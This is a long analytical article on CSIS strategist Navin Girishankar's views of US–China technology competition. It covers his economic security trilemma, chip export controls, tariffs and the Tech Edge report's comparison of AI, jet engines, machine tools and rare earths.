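# Navin Girishankar on AI, economic security and US–China technology competition

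## Who is Navin Girishankar, and what does he mean by economic security?

Navin Girishankar is an American policy strategist who writes about economic and technological competition between the United States and China, especially in artificial intelligence and semiconductors. Since July 2024 he has worked at a bipartisan Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as the first president of its Economic Security and Technology Department. Economic security is the use of economic policy to protect a country's prosperity, supply chains and technology from rivals and shocks.

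Before that he spent more than two decades at the World Bank, working in policy, finance and evaluation, according to CSIS (2024). A working paper he wrote there in 2009, *Innovating development finance*, dealt partly with ways of drawing private money into public services, an interest he has kept. After the World Bank he joined the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, where he advised sovereign wealth funds. He became senior counselor to the deputy secretary of commerce in January 2022, India-West reported in *CSIS Names Navin Girishankar Head Of Economic Security*. That August, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion in incentives for companies that make chips in the United States. CSIS credits Girishankar with helping to shape the investment framework behind the act and other federal technology spending.

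So he now assesses industrial policy that he worked on. The author's note on his best-known CSIS essay, from October 2024, gives only his CSIS title, though the press release from the same day mentions his time at Commerce. He readily lists that policy's failures, but his claims of success need outside support more than his criticisms do.

CSIS formed the department by merging nearly a dozen of its programs. CSIS (2026) lists seven programs under it, including ones on Chinese business, energy and India. CSIS (2025) says another, the Wadhwani AI Center, studies American leadership in AI, from data centers to applications. The department has more than 50 staff and about 100 affiliates, who publish research, question officials at public events and make podcasts.

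### Whose views are whose

Readers can easily credit Girishankar with a colleague's idea because he works with so many people. CSIS's *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race* (2024), the department's first report, contains 13 essays, and he signed only the introduction. But at least one website that reprints the whole report credits it to "Navin Girishankar, et al." A reader there could mistakenly attribute to him his colleague Barath Harithas's proposal that the government approve trusted chip traders in advance instead of blacklisting suspicious ones.

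The work Girishankar signs alone is the best evidence of what he thinks: the 2024 introduction, articles in *Foreign Affairs* and *The National Interest*, and a July 2026 report on South Korea, *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*. (A CSIS report of November 2026 has almost the same title, but CSIS credits it to its "scholars".) The opening letter of the department's newsletter, which he also signs, is nearly as good, but the long list of publications after it is his colleagues' work. In *America's Technology Long Game* (2026), he distinguishes his own arguments from shared work by calling the *Tech Edge* report on competing with China "our" report and the *Foreign Affairs* article what "I've argued".

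CSIS lists 14 authors for *Tech Edge*, with Girishankar first. It seems fair to hold him to its main thesis, but not to every number in it. His podcast, *Betting on America*, is weaker evidence of his views, because a host's questions show what interests him more than what he believes. Its November 2026 episode, *AI and Economic Security*, is a compilation of guests' remarks.

The online retailer Coupang helps pay for the department's South Korea project, and CSIS's *CESTA* page for that project includes a commentary Girishankar wrote in July 2025. In his 2026 report on South Korea, Girishankar uses Coupang's dealings with Korean regulators to argue for more predictable enforcement. CSIS says that general funds paid for the report and that it had no direct sponsor.

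### Promote, protect, partner

A Council on Foreign Relations (2025) task force calls economic security "the convergence of national security and economics" and names the tools the United States has used to pursue it over the past decade. Four of them come up often in Girishankar's work.

An export control bars a company from selling a listed item abroad without a government license, which the government can refuse. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department used such controls to cut off sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the software and equipment needed to make them. Gregory Allen, another CSIS colleague, explains in his essay for *Staying Ahead* that the rules cover all of China, not just its military, because Beijing has deliberately blurred the line between its commercial technology companies and its armed forces.

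The CHIPS Act subsidizes companies with public grants to build factories they would otherwise build elsewhere or not at all. According to Elrod (2023), in *CHIPS for America Delivering Results One-Year In*, one of the Act's official aims is to provide "only" the amount needed to bring in private investment.

Investment screening lets a government review and block foreign purchases of its country's companies. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, though President Trump later allowed the deal. Screening can also cover investment abroad, as with the Treasury's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

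A tariff is a tax on imports. In 2025 the United States announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 26 percent on South Korean goods, then agreed in July to cut it to 15 percent, according to the Indian think tank ORF.

Girishankar sorts these tools into three groups. *Promote* measures, such as subsidies, tax breaks and research money, build industry at home. *Protect* measures keep technology and markets from rivals through export controls, sanctions, investment screening and what he calls strategic tariffs. *Partner* measures are agreements with other governments on supply chains, energy and joint research. He did not invent the scheme. A 2021 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, organized a national technology strategy under promote, protect, partner and a fourth heading, plan. The Atlantic Council has its own version, "promote, protect, and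 coordinate".

Girishankar groups measures by their purpose, so the same tool can fall into different groups. In 2024 he put tariffs under "protect". In the 2026 report on South Korea, he describes the United States as using tariffs to compel countries with large trade surpluses to invest in American industry, which is a "promote" aim.

Girishankar takes a broad view of economic security. In the first issue of *The Economic Security Spotlight*, the department's newsletter, he wrote that commercial and technological competition now determines national security as much as traditional defense does. He set the goal as the prosperity, security and resilience of "the United States and its partners". By July 2026 he was also arguing that economic security "cannot remain a purely defensive project", and that a country achieves it by supplying the capital, standards and technology around which others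 organize their industries.

### The trilemma

In the October 2024 essay *Resolving the Emerging Economic Security Trilemma*, Girishankar asks whether promote, protect and partner add up to a strategy. He begins by claiming that postwar economic policy left the United States exposed to China, to economic disruption at home and to global crises such as pandemics. He thinks the country may be living through five "Sputnik moments" at once, in chips, AI, quantum computing, climate technology and biotechnology. He then reviews the Biden administration's record.

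Under "promote," he reports over $900 billion in private investment commitments in four years, across chips, clean power and other strategic sectors. This is in line with other reports, such as Manufacturing Dive's mid-2024 figure of $877 billion for manufacturing projects announced since Biden took office. But companies can delay or cancel the plants they commit to, and they would have built some of these without any subsidy. Girishankar doesn't estimate how many, so the figure is a sign of companies' interest, not a measure of how much investment the policy caused.

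On protection, Girishankar says the US export controls of 2022 and 2023 "blunted" China's access to sensitive AI chips. But he adds that Beijing responded with industrial policies meant to design American technology out of Chinese products, and with its own restrictions on processed minerals that makers of chips and electric cars need.

Girishankar is most critical of Partner. Japan, South Korea and the European Union feared that American subsidies, tax breaks and domestic sourcing rules would lead to a subsidy race that would hurt their own industries. Washington offered other countries new cooperation agreements, chiefly the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework and a similar arrangement in the Americas, but neither offered what those countries wanted most: easier access to the American market or substantial financing. He blames this partly on domestic politics.

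He draws the trilemma from this record. Policymakers can pursue any two of the three sets of measures, "but not without sacrificing the third". His example is a government that promotes its own industries and protects sensitive technology but gives up deep integration with its supply chain partners.

He doesn't spell out how that would happen, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a South Korean chipmaker has the money for one new plant, which would cost $10 billion at home and $13 billion in Arizona, so it plans to build at home. Washington then offers $4 billion on the conditions that the company buy its chemicals from American suppliers and not expand in China. The cost in Arizona falls to $9 billion, and the plant goes there. The United States gains a factory and the new supply is out of China's reach, but South Korea loses the plant, and a Japanese chemicals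 company loses the orders unless it moves to Arizona too. Seoul could win the plant back with a little over $1 billion, and Washington could then raise its bid. After a few rounds of this race, which the allies feared, the winning government would pay far more for the same plant.

### Does the conflict have to happen?

The conflict in that example arises because the company has money for only one plant. If demand for chips is strong enough for it to build in both countries, the American subsidy need not take anything from South Korea.

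Girishankar hedges on this point, writing that his trilemma is "not quite an impossible trinity", a phrase borrowed from international economics. The original trinity holds that a country cannot fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates all at once. If it holds interest rates below those abroad, investors move their money out and sell the currency until the fixed rate breaks. Girishankar's 2024 account of the economic security trilemma lists frictions but doesn't give a comparable mechanism.

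The word "sacrificing" is also unclear. If it means abandoning the third group, his own account of the Biden years is evidence against the claim, because the administration pursued all three at once, if unevenly. If it means losing some of the third, the claim is probably true but close to the observation that policies involve trade-offs.

A real trilemma would also need each pair of goals to undermine the third, and his evidence covers only one case, in which promoting and protecting together strain partnering. A government that builds at home and shares its technology freely with allies might see controlled technology leak through them. One that opens its market to win allied support for its controls might lose factories. Girishankar makes neither argument. Much of his essay suggests instead that promoting and protecting depend on partnering. He writes that export controls need the cooperation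 of European and Asian governments, and that competition and joint research with allies drive innovation. On that account, a government that neglects partnership will end up with weaker controls and weaker industry.

The failure of the cooperation agreements is also ambiguous. Washington withheld market access largely because trade deals are unpopular at home, which is a real constraint, but neither a chip factory in Arizona nor a ban on selling AI chips to China made withholding it necessary.

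In 2024 Girishankar reported allies' concerns about being harmed, but he gave no figure for investment that Japan or South Korea lost. His 2026 report makes a large loss look less likely, at least in chips. South Korea's semiconductor exports rose 22 percent in 2025 to a record $173.4 billion because of demand for AI memory, while Korean companies were sharply increasing their investment in the United States and reducing it in China. Some of the money going to America may therefore have been diverted from China rather than Korea. The export figures don't settle whether Korea lost investment, since exports in 2025 came largely from plants that companies had decided on years earlier.

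The harm that protect measures do to South Korea is easier to see. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korea's Strategies to Cope With a Changing Global Trading System*, the country's chip industry makes over 40 percent of its chips in China, and American restrictions prevent it from upgrading its plants there, which risk becoming obsolete.

A counterexample to the trilemma would be a policy that serves all three aims. It might offer subsidies to allied companies on equal terms, count materials from allied countries as domestic, and coordinate export controls so that companies in one allied country don't take the Chinese sales that companies in another give up. It would also have to add capacity instead of moving it. The CHIPS Act already offered subsidies to allied companies on equal terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce awarded Samsung more than $4.7 billion, South Korea's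 SK hynix up to $458 million and Taiwan's GlobalWafers up to $406 million. These awards help the companies but may not help their home countries, because the factories are in the United States.

Girishankar has since proposed something closer to a full counterexample to the trilemma. In the 2026 report he suggests a joint US–South Korean fund that would combine Korean investment with American public and institutional money to invest in chips, AI infrastructure, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. He also points to Korea Zinc's planned rare-earth processing venture in Tennessee, in which a US government investment office takes part. A venture like that builds industry in America, reduces dependence on China and gives a Korean company a lasting place in the supply chain. If such projects work at scale, the trilemma is more a result of badly designed policy than an unavoidable constraint.

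The difficulty is that the Korean money for the fund would come from investments Seoul agreed to in a trade deal, under threat of tariffs, and an ally that invests under pressure may not feel much like a partner. Brookings' *Can America and South Korea strengthen ties amid economic frictions* (2026) describes a relationship in which cooperation on AI, semiconductors and shipbuilding has grown while economic disputes continue. CNAS (2026) likewise finds that the two governments' similar priorities "do not always translate into tangible cooperation". A frequent tension among the three aims, which governments can manage well or badly, is enough to explain both accounts without the stronger claim that one aim must always give way.

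## What does he think export controls and tariffs can achieve?

Girishankar thinks that export controls on chips have given the United States more time but have also had drawbacks, and that the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 have mostly weakened the country. He criticizes Washington for adopting both without working out how China and America's allies would respond.

### His verdict on chip controls

In October 2024, Girishankar claimed that export controls had blunted China's access to AI chips, but he also warned about workarounds and mineral restrictions. In his December 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *America Needs Economic Warriors*, he wrote that the controls "appeared to temporarily preserve" the American advantage in leading-edge chips. He added that Biden's chip policies had fueled China's drive to make its own advanced chips and had inspired Beijing to restrict exports of rare earths,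 which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

In this account, export controls bring a quick benefit and later harms. A Chinese AI company that can no longer buy chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, slows down at once. It has to pay smugglers a premium or use weaker Chinese chips, which means buying more chips and more electricity to run them. But it also starts buying AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which it used to pass over, and Huawei can spend the money on a better chip. After some years the ban hurts the AI company much less. Meanwhile, Beijing retaliates by restricting something that American companies can't easily buy elsewhere. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and how much damage the retaliation does.

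### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, disputes the idea that controls pushed China into chipmaking. Beijing has put billions of dollars into domestic chip companies through a national fund since 2014, and has included self-sufficiency in chips in its industrial plans since 2015. FDD dates the American chip controls to after 2019. This timing is good evidence that the controls didn't start China's drive, but they may still have sped it up, and the word "fueled" can describe a drive that already existed.

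Girishankar's colleague Gregory Allen gave better evidence on that point in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, in which he spoke for himself and not for CSIS. In April 2018 the United States imposed controls on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip sector. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers because it feared American controls, although no significant ones applied to it yet. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time.

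Allen concludes that controls made China want its own chip industry more, but he treats whether China succeeds in building one as a separate question. He cites a 2024 analysis by the equity research firm Bernstein Research of China's progress in different parts of the chip industry. He reads it as showing that the market and the technical difficulty of each part predict progress better than the controls do. China also came to dominate solar cells and advanced quickly in electric cars without any American controls.

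These comparisons are evidence against the simple claim that controls speed China up. They offer only slightly more support for the claim that controls slow it down, because Washington chose to restrict some of the world's hardest technologies, where China's progress would probably have been slow anyway. Allen himself warns against drawing confident conclusions from such cases.

If the controls did convince Beijing not to depend on American chips, selling the chips again may not change its mind. FDD notes that after Trump authorized licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, the Chinese state issued guidance against relying on American chips. In January 2026, a CSIS podcast discussed a new American export policy for Nvidia's more powerful H200 and Beijing's decision to block imports of it. Emily Harding, also of CSIS, said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the argument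 that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

### How much time have the controls bought?

Allen makes a large claim for them. Without the Biden administration's controls, he says, it is "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. (A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can train a single model. The largest in March 2025 had a little over 200,000.)

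The cost of such a cluster gives a rough check on this. At Allen's prices of $25,000 to $60,000 per chip, a million chips cost $25 billion to $60 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The chips for one cluster would use about half of that planned investment at the low price and exceed it at the high price. By comparison, Allen expects five American companies to spend over $450 billion on AI in 2026.

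So China might have been short of money as well as chips, and Brookings blames both for its labs' lack of compute. On the other hand, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that the chip bans were. Alibaba might also plan to spend more if it could buy whatever it wanted, and the Chinese state could have paid for part of a cluster. Allen's "possible" seems right to me​

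, but "perhaps even likely" needs more evidence than he gives.

Chip manufacturing offers stronger evidence of a delay. Engineers label generations of chips in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. In 2018 Huawei launched a 7-nanometer phone processor only weeks after Apple, and in 2019 it launched a 7-nanometer AI chip, a year before Nvidia sold one. Huawei relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and in 2020 the first Trump administration temporarily cut off that supply. It also kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had reportedly ordered one in April 2018. Allen says SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometers for years.

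Another CSIS colleague, Barath Harithas, explained in the department's 2024 report why controls on machines hold up better than controls on chips. The Dutch company ASML sold only 53 of its state-of-the-art EUV machines in 2023. Each cost about $350 million, filled 13 truck-sized containers and needed support after the sale. Nvidia shipped over a million leading-edge chips that year at about $40,000 each, and one freight box can hold 609 of them, worth about $24 million.

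Chip smuggling has been considerable. Allen's essay in the same report cites at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million, while the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls had fewer than 600 employees. But at $40,000 per chip, eight deals of $100 million would bring in 20,000 chips, about a tenth of the number in the largest cluster of early 2025. FDD adds that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, which makes large systems hard to build. Girishankar's brief assessment of "export controls" doesn't distinguish between obtaining chips and building large systems with them.

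The historical evidence on long-run effects is less encouraging. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks at CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The system's growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The paper calls China "a more adept target". Still, the Soviet Union never caught up in computing, so a technological lead can last even when some restricted technology gets through.

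Girishankar's word "temporarily" puts him close to his colleague Wessner (2026), who argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Schiffer (2026) goes further in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, arguing that controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind America's. That is a small gap after four years of controls, but it might have been smaller, or China might have led, if Chinese labs had been able to get all the chips they wanted.

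### Do the controls hurt American companies?

Critics of the controls say that American companies lose Chinese revenue they would have spent on research, and that their Chinese rivals gain the customers. Allen replies that the demand moves elsewhere. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, regardless of which country produces them. If a factory in Taiwan makes the chips that a Chinese factory can't, the Taiwanese factory buys the chipmaking machines instead.

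This answer works less well for a Chinese customer that switches to a Chinese supplier and stays there. FDD cites Nvidia's value of about $4 trillion as evidence that American suppliers are thriving, but Nvidia could have prospered and still lost business. The cost to Nvidia probably depends on supply. As long as it can sell every chip it can get made, other buyers will take the ones that China can't have. If supply catches up with demand, each lost Chinese order becomes a lost sale.

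### What evidence could settle the argument?

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls, but researchers could make better comparisons than the ones above. They could pair chipmaking tools that are about equally hard to build, only one of which Washington restricted, and track the share of each that Chinese companies supply. If Girishankar is right about substitutes, that share should rise faster for the restricted tool. If FDD is right, it should rise no faster, and the Chinese tools should stay worse than foreign ones.

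A high markup on smuggled chips over the American price means that Chinese buyers still lack a good alternative. A shrinking markup would mean that either Chinese chips or the smugglers are getting better. Changes in the export rules are less useful as experiments than they look, because Beijing can refuse chips that the US allows to be sold, as it did with the H200. Girishankar could make his claim easier to test by saying how long "temporarily" is, because a two-year delay would justify very different policies from a ten-year one.

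### Retaliation and the rules in late 2026

There is strong evidence that China retaliated, though the causes are mixed. Girishankar reported Chinese mineral restrictions in 2024, before Trump's second-term tariffs, so those tariffs can't have caused them. In 2025, US export controls and the new tariffs were in force together. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at CSIS, said in February 2026 that China had used rare earths to push back against Trump and gained the upper hand. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the result as a "two-way leverage contest".

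Washington has since been more cautious. The US and China began a pause on new export controls in mid-October 2025, according to the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2026). In August 2026 ICAS found that the pause was breaking down. The Commerce Department was still mostly holding back, but the Federal Communications Commission had banned imports of Chinese drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robotic devices. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from April 2026, warns that governments now negotiate over controls in trade deals, putting the controls' credibility at risk. If a rival can get one control lifted through bargaining, it has a reason to retaliate against the next.

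*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) covers the rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute. A ban on shipping chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from training a model on chips it rents in a foreign data center. FDD had already named chips rented abroad as one possible source of DeepSeek's compute.

Both governments have also considered controlling AI models themselves. On June 12, 2026, the United States placed export controls on the two most capable models of the American company Anthropic, the first time it had treated a leading model as a controlled item. It later removed them, according to *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR). In July, Jamison (2026) cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of its own most advanced models,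 though he treated them as unconfirmed in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. Such controls would do little about models that Chinese companies have already released for anyone to download.

### His case against the tariffs

President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs on April 2, 2025. Five days later, in CSIS's *America's Isolation vs. Innovation Impulse*, Girishankar described a "trade war of our own making" and called the tariff plan chaotic and incoherent. He had some sympathy for the grievance behind it, writing that policymakers of the last two generations had discounted the harm that trade, technology and Chinese mercantilism did to American workers. But in his view the administration hadn't made clear whether it wanted tariffs for leverage or revenue.

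Using tariffs to raise revenue conflicts with using them as leverage or to bring factories home. A 25 percent tariff on $100 billion of imports, for example, would raise $25 billion a year. If the tariff works as leverage, the other country makes a concession, Washington lifts the tariff, and the revenue stops. If it brings factories home and imports fall by half, the revenue falls to $12.5 billion.

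By January 2026 Girishankar's list of the administration's goals had grown to include stopping fentanyl, reducing trade deficits, acquiring territory, securing energy and making allies spend more on defense. A defender could reply that a government can use one tool to bargain for several things, and that this one got some of them. Girishankar accepts that the tariffs extracted investment commitments from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. His objection is strongest when an ally can't tell which concession would end the threat, because it then has less reason to concede and more reason to look for other partners. He sees this hedging in Canada's deal with China. His colleagues reported that Canada and the European Union appeared to have agreed to let in more Chinese-made electric cars, though cheap cars would tempt them even without US threats.

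He also objects to the uncertainty around tariffs. In Geneva in May 2025, the United States and China agreed to cut their tariffs, by some estimates to about 40 percent on Chinese goods and 33 percent on American ones. Girishankar wrote afterward in CSIS's *From Tariffs to Tech Power* that these rates were still too high. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorize them. The administration turned to a different law, with a 15 percent tariff that could last only about 150 days. Girishankar said at CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026) that about $150 billion in revenue from the old tariffs was in "legal limbo". His colleague Sujai Shivakumar said there that many firms were waiting out the volatility instead of making long-term investments.

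Girishankar's broadest objection is that a trade war makes it harder to win a technology race. In April 2025 he told reporters that the tariffs would weaken the United States in chips, AI and quantum computing, MeriTalk reported. At an event in 2026, he said that tariffs make it harder to build an advantage in these technologies because their supply chains are global. An American data center, for example, needs imported electrical equipment. But Joseph Majkut, who runs the CSIS energy program, said at the same event that energy projects did not yet seem to be getting canceled because of higher costs. His remark is consistent with tariffs slowing American technology, but it doesn't support a claim that they make the race unwinnable.

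Girishankar's weakest claim is that Trump's first-term tariffs did not reduce the trade deficit with China. US Census Bureau figures show the goods deficit falling from about $375 billion in 2017 to about $310 billion in 2020, though the pandemic distorted trade that year. A better argument is that the deficit with one country is a poor test, because companies can buy the same goods through Vietnam or Mexico. Kennedy's summary of 2025 fits this: the deficit with China fell, but the overall American trade deficit reached a record, and so did China's surplus with the world​

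The administration has since turned to new tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. In *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, Kennedy and Reade (2026) find that these tariffs have not achieved their economic aims either, and make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together against China's trade practices.

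## How does he think the United States can stay ahead of China?

Export controls can give the United States time, but it still has to use that time. Girishankar's fullest account of how to do so is CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026), which he wrote with 13 colleagues. They argue that the country can't stay ahead by leading in AI alone, because AI also depends on machine tools, refined metals and other unglamorous products. They say it needs to make these products or have allies that do. They call strength across several types of technology "technological dexterity".

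Girishankar and his co-authors ask why China has had such uneven results across the many industries in which it has invested money and political effort. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and its AI models come close to America's. But after almost five decades of work on airliners and their engines, it had no engine of its own in commercial flight in January 2026. They doubt that research budgets or patent counts can explain the difference, and look instead at each country's technology ecosystem: the firms, researchers, institutions, policies and allied networks that turn discoveries into products used at scale.

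### Four building blocks and four types of technology

In their scheme, an ecosystem has four building blocks. Economy-wide fundamentals are conditions that every industry shares, such as stable prices, reliable courts and access to capital, labor and energy. Technology-specific enablers, such as research funding, technical standards and training, serve one field. Ecosystem governance is the ability of government and companies to coordinate and update rules quickly. Enterprise strategies are what firms do themselves, such as developing new designs with their suppliers and customers.

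Different technologies need different mixes of these. The authors sort technologies by how widely other industries use them and how complex they are to produce. *Stack* technologies, such as AI and advanced chips, have many uses and are complex to produce. They have layers (chips, cloud computing, models, applications), and a company can improve one layer without waiting for the others. *Precision* technologies, such as jet engines, are just as complex but have few uses. *Production* technologies, such as machine tools, have many uses and simpler supply chains. *Base* technologies, such as rare earths, have narrower uses and are simpler to produce, but other industries can't do without them.

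The paper compares the two countries in one technology of each type. It grades them on the last three building blocks using a five-step scale: Dominant, Advanced, Competitive, Emerging and Lagging. The table gives the grades for enablers, governance and enterprise strategy, in that order.

| Type | Case | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | AI | Dominant, Advanced, Advanced | Competitive, Competitive, Advanced |
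| Precision | Jet engines | Advanced, Competitive, Advanced | Lagging, Emerging, Lagging |
| Production | High-end machine tools | Competitive, Emerging, Emerging | Competitive, Emerging, Emerging |
| Base | Rare earths | Emerging, Competitive, Emerging | Dominant, Dominant, Advanced |

These grades are judgments, but the paper scores economy-wide fundamentals with a formula. It takes indicators that cover at least 75 countries and turns each country's result into a score of 50 + 20z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the country beats the world average. A country's index is the plain average of its scores. China's is 55, a quarter of a standard deviation above the world average. Since every indicator counts equally, China's good infrastructure can make up for its weak rule of law. This fits poorly with the paper's main idea that different technologies need different things.

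### What the four comparisons found

**AI.** The authors count 40 notable American models to China's 15. Those figures are for 2024 and match Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. *Research and Development* (2026) counted 50 to 30 for 2025. The American total seems to have grown, yet the 2026 chapter reports that releases fell in every major region. This discrepancy probably arises because the research group Epoch AI, which keeps the database, continually adds older models to it. The ratio of American to Chinese models fell from 2.7 to 1.7, though some of that change may also come from the revisions.

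Counting models is a poor way to measure their quality. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. In late 2026 the strongest models are still American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months.

Chinese labs have managed this with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with nearly three-quarters for the United States, according to the paper's figures for early 2025. Kyle Chan described some of their methods in written testimony for a House committee. The labs' models use only a subset of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a large model needs less computing power to run. DeepSeek also developed a version of attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens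 of a text to one another, that requires less computation, and another Chinese lab, Z.ai, adopted it.

*Tech Edge* also credits American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, with 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, but gives no year for the figure. Stanford HAI counts installed computing power instead of sales, and finds that Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's total, Google and Amazon much of the rest, and Huawei a small but growing share. American companies therefore still design most AI chips, but *Tech Edge*'s word "controls" is too strong, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the leading ones.

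Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) objects more broadly to measures like these. It argues that looking only at chips, leading models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it is, and hides areas where China could do well, such as 6G networks and the devices that will run AI. Girishankar and his co-authors share some of this worry. They report that only 7 percent of large American firms have fully deployed AI across their organizations.

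A new family of jet engines can cost $10 billion and take 10 to 15 years to certify. Once airlines fly the engine, its maker earns most of its revenue from maintenance and uses flight data to design the next one. A Chinese maker with no engines in flight gets neither the money nor the data. China's C919 airliner therefore flies on engines from a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. Beijing hopes to have its own engine in commercial use by 2030, but the authors say its aviation sector has missed every target it has set.

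**Machine tools** cut and shape the metal parts of other machines. The United States was the largest producer in 1980, with 20 percent of the world market, but by 1985 it had become the largest importer. Chinese firms now make about a third of the world's machine tools, mostly cheaper ones. Japanese, German, Italian and Swiss firms lead at the high end, where makers adapt each machine to the customer's factory and learn from the data the machine sends back.

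**Rare earths.** China mines 60 percent of the world's rare earths and processes over 90 percent, though the text again gives no year for these figures. China leads partly because it tolerates losses. In a made-up example, a refinery costs $100 million, and investors could earn 8 percent elsewhere. If low prices let it earn only 3 percent, they are $5 million a year worse off and won't build another. A Chinese state bank may keep lending to Chinese refineries anyway, and once the foreign ones have closed, the Chinese refineries can set the price.

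Losses are only part of the explanation, since China also became very good at refining. Chinese firms filed 26,000 rare-earth patents between 1950 and 2018, against about 10,000 by American firms. Beijing also merged hundreds of mines into two state-owned groups. When it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, smugglers undermined the ban, but its restrictions in 2025 worked much better.

### Is one case per type enough?

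The four cases can't show that the type of technology explains who leads. China's jet engine makers are state-owned and its AI labs are private, and the authors blame state ownership for some of the trouble with engines. Western governments and companies have also guarded engine technology closely. With only one Precision technology in the comparison, nobody can tell which of these causes matters most. The authors also class DNA sequencing and medical imaging as Precision and say China is rising in both, which suggests that complex production is not much of a barrier in itself.

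*Tech Edge* also sorts technologies loosely. It classes steel as a technology with narrow uses, although carmakers, builders and shipyards all buy it. It classes batteries as a Base technology, but Girishankar's report on South Korea, published six months later, classes them as a Precision technology. The category affects policy because *Tech Edge* prescribes guaranteed public purchases for Base technologies and long research partnerships for Precision ones.

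A better test would grade five or six technologies of each type and check whether the grades vary less within types than between them. *The Tech Edge*, CSIS's page for the project, announces a planned series of studies of single technologies, which could supply the cases.

### Why not just stay ahead in AI?

Girishankar and his co-authors list six myths about the technology race, and one is that America can win by focusing on frontier fields such as AI and quantum computing. They reply that AI depends on a supply chain that runs through China. A Chinese refinery separates rare earths from ore, often in hundreds of chemical steps, and a factory turns them into powerful magnets. Chipmaking machines use such magnets in the motors that position silicon wafers. TSMC uses the machines to make Nvidia's chips, and an American lab trains its models on those chips. Beijing could therefore hold back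 American AI by restricting exports of rare earths or magnets.

A cutoff of rare earth magnets could harm AI, but slowly. TSMC's existing machines would keep running without new magnets, so a cutoff would first delay new machines, then new chip factories, and only later the AI labs. ASML sells few of its most advanced machines each year, so a modest stockpile of magnets could probably cover several years of production. Carmakers need far more magnets and would suffer sooner. The risk to AI is therefore a good reason to keep a stockpile and a second supplier, but a weaker reason to rebuild a whole industry.

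The authors make a better argument about what they call the missing middle, the costly stage of engineering, testing and scaling between the laboratory and the market. Suppose a startup invents a better way to package chips. It has to package thousands of chips on a trial production line to show that few come out faulty. A research grant is too small to pay for that, and a bank finds it too risky. So the startup turns to a big manufacturer, which keeps the test data, or to a factory abroad, which learns from the work and may invent the next version itself. The authors say the United States has lost between a third and nearly half of its firms in trades such as forging, toolmaking and metal casting since the late 1990s.

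Countries that specialize narrowly can still do very well. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has the only company that makes EUV machines. Both buy most of what they need from friendly countries. The authors accept this approach for machine tools, for which they want the United States to rely on Japan and Europe. In that case, dexterity belongs to an alliance and depends on how well Washington treats its allies.

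### The three strategies

Girishankar and his co-authors call their first strategy "playing all the keys", which means building strength in all four types of technology. Their main new proposal is a Technology Dexterity Fund, which would pool money from the US government, private American investors and allies. It would invest in areas such as chip packaging, magnets and machine tools, and pay in installments as a plant met targets for output, quality and cost. They also propose steering research money from the CHIPS Act toward Base and Production technologies.

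The second strategy is speed. An American mine takes about 29 years to go from discovery to production, and data centers wait three to five years for a grid connection, while China can build a battery factory in under two years. He and his co-authors want binding deadlines for permits. These would help with grid connections, but probably less with mines, because the 29 years also include exploration and the search for financing. To help startups get from prototype to mass production, they want Manufacturing USA, a network of public-private research institutes, to run shared pilot production lines. Only about 5 percent of its more than 450 projects have reached pilot production. The institutes would also hold the test data, so that a startup wouldn't depend on one big manufacturer.

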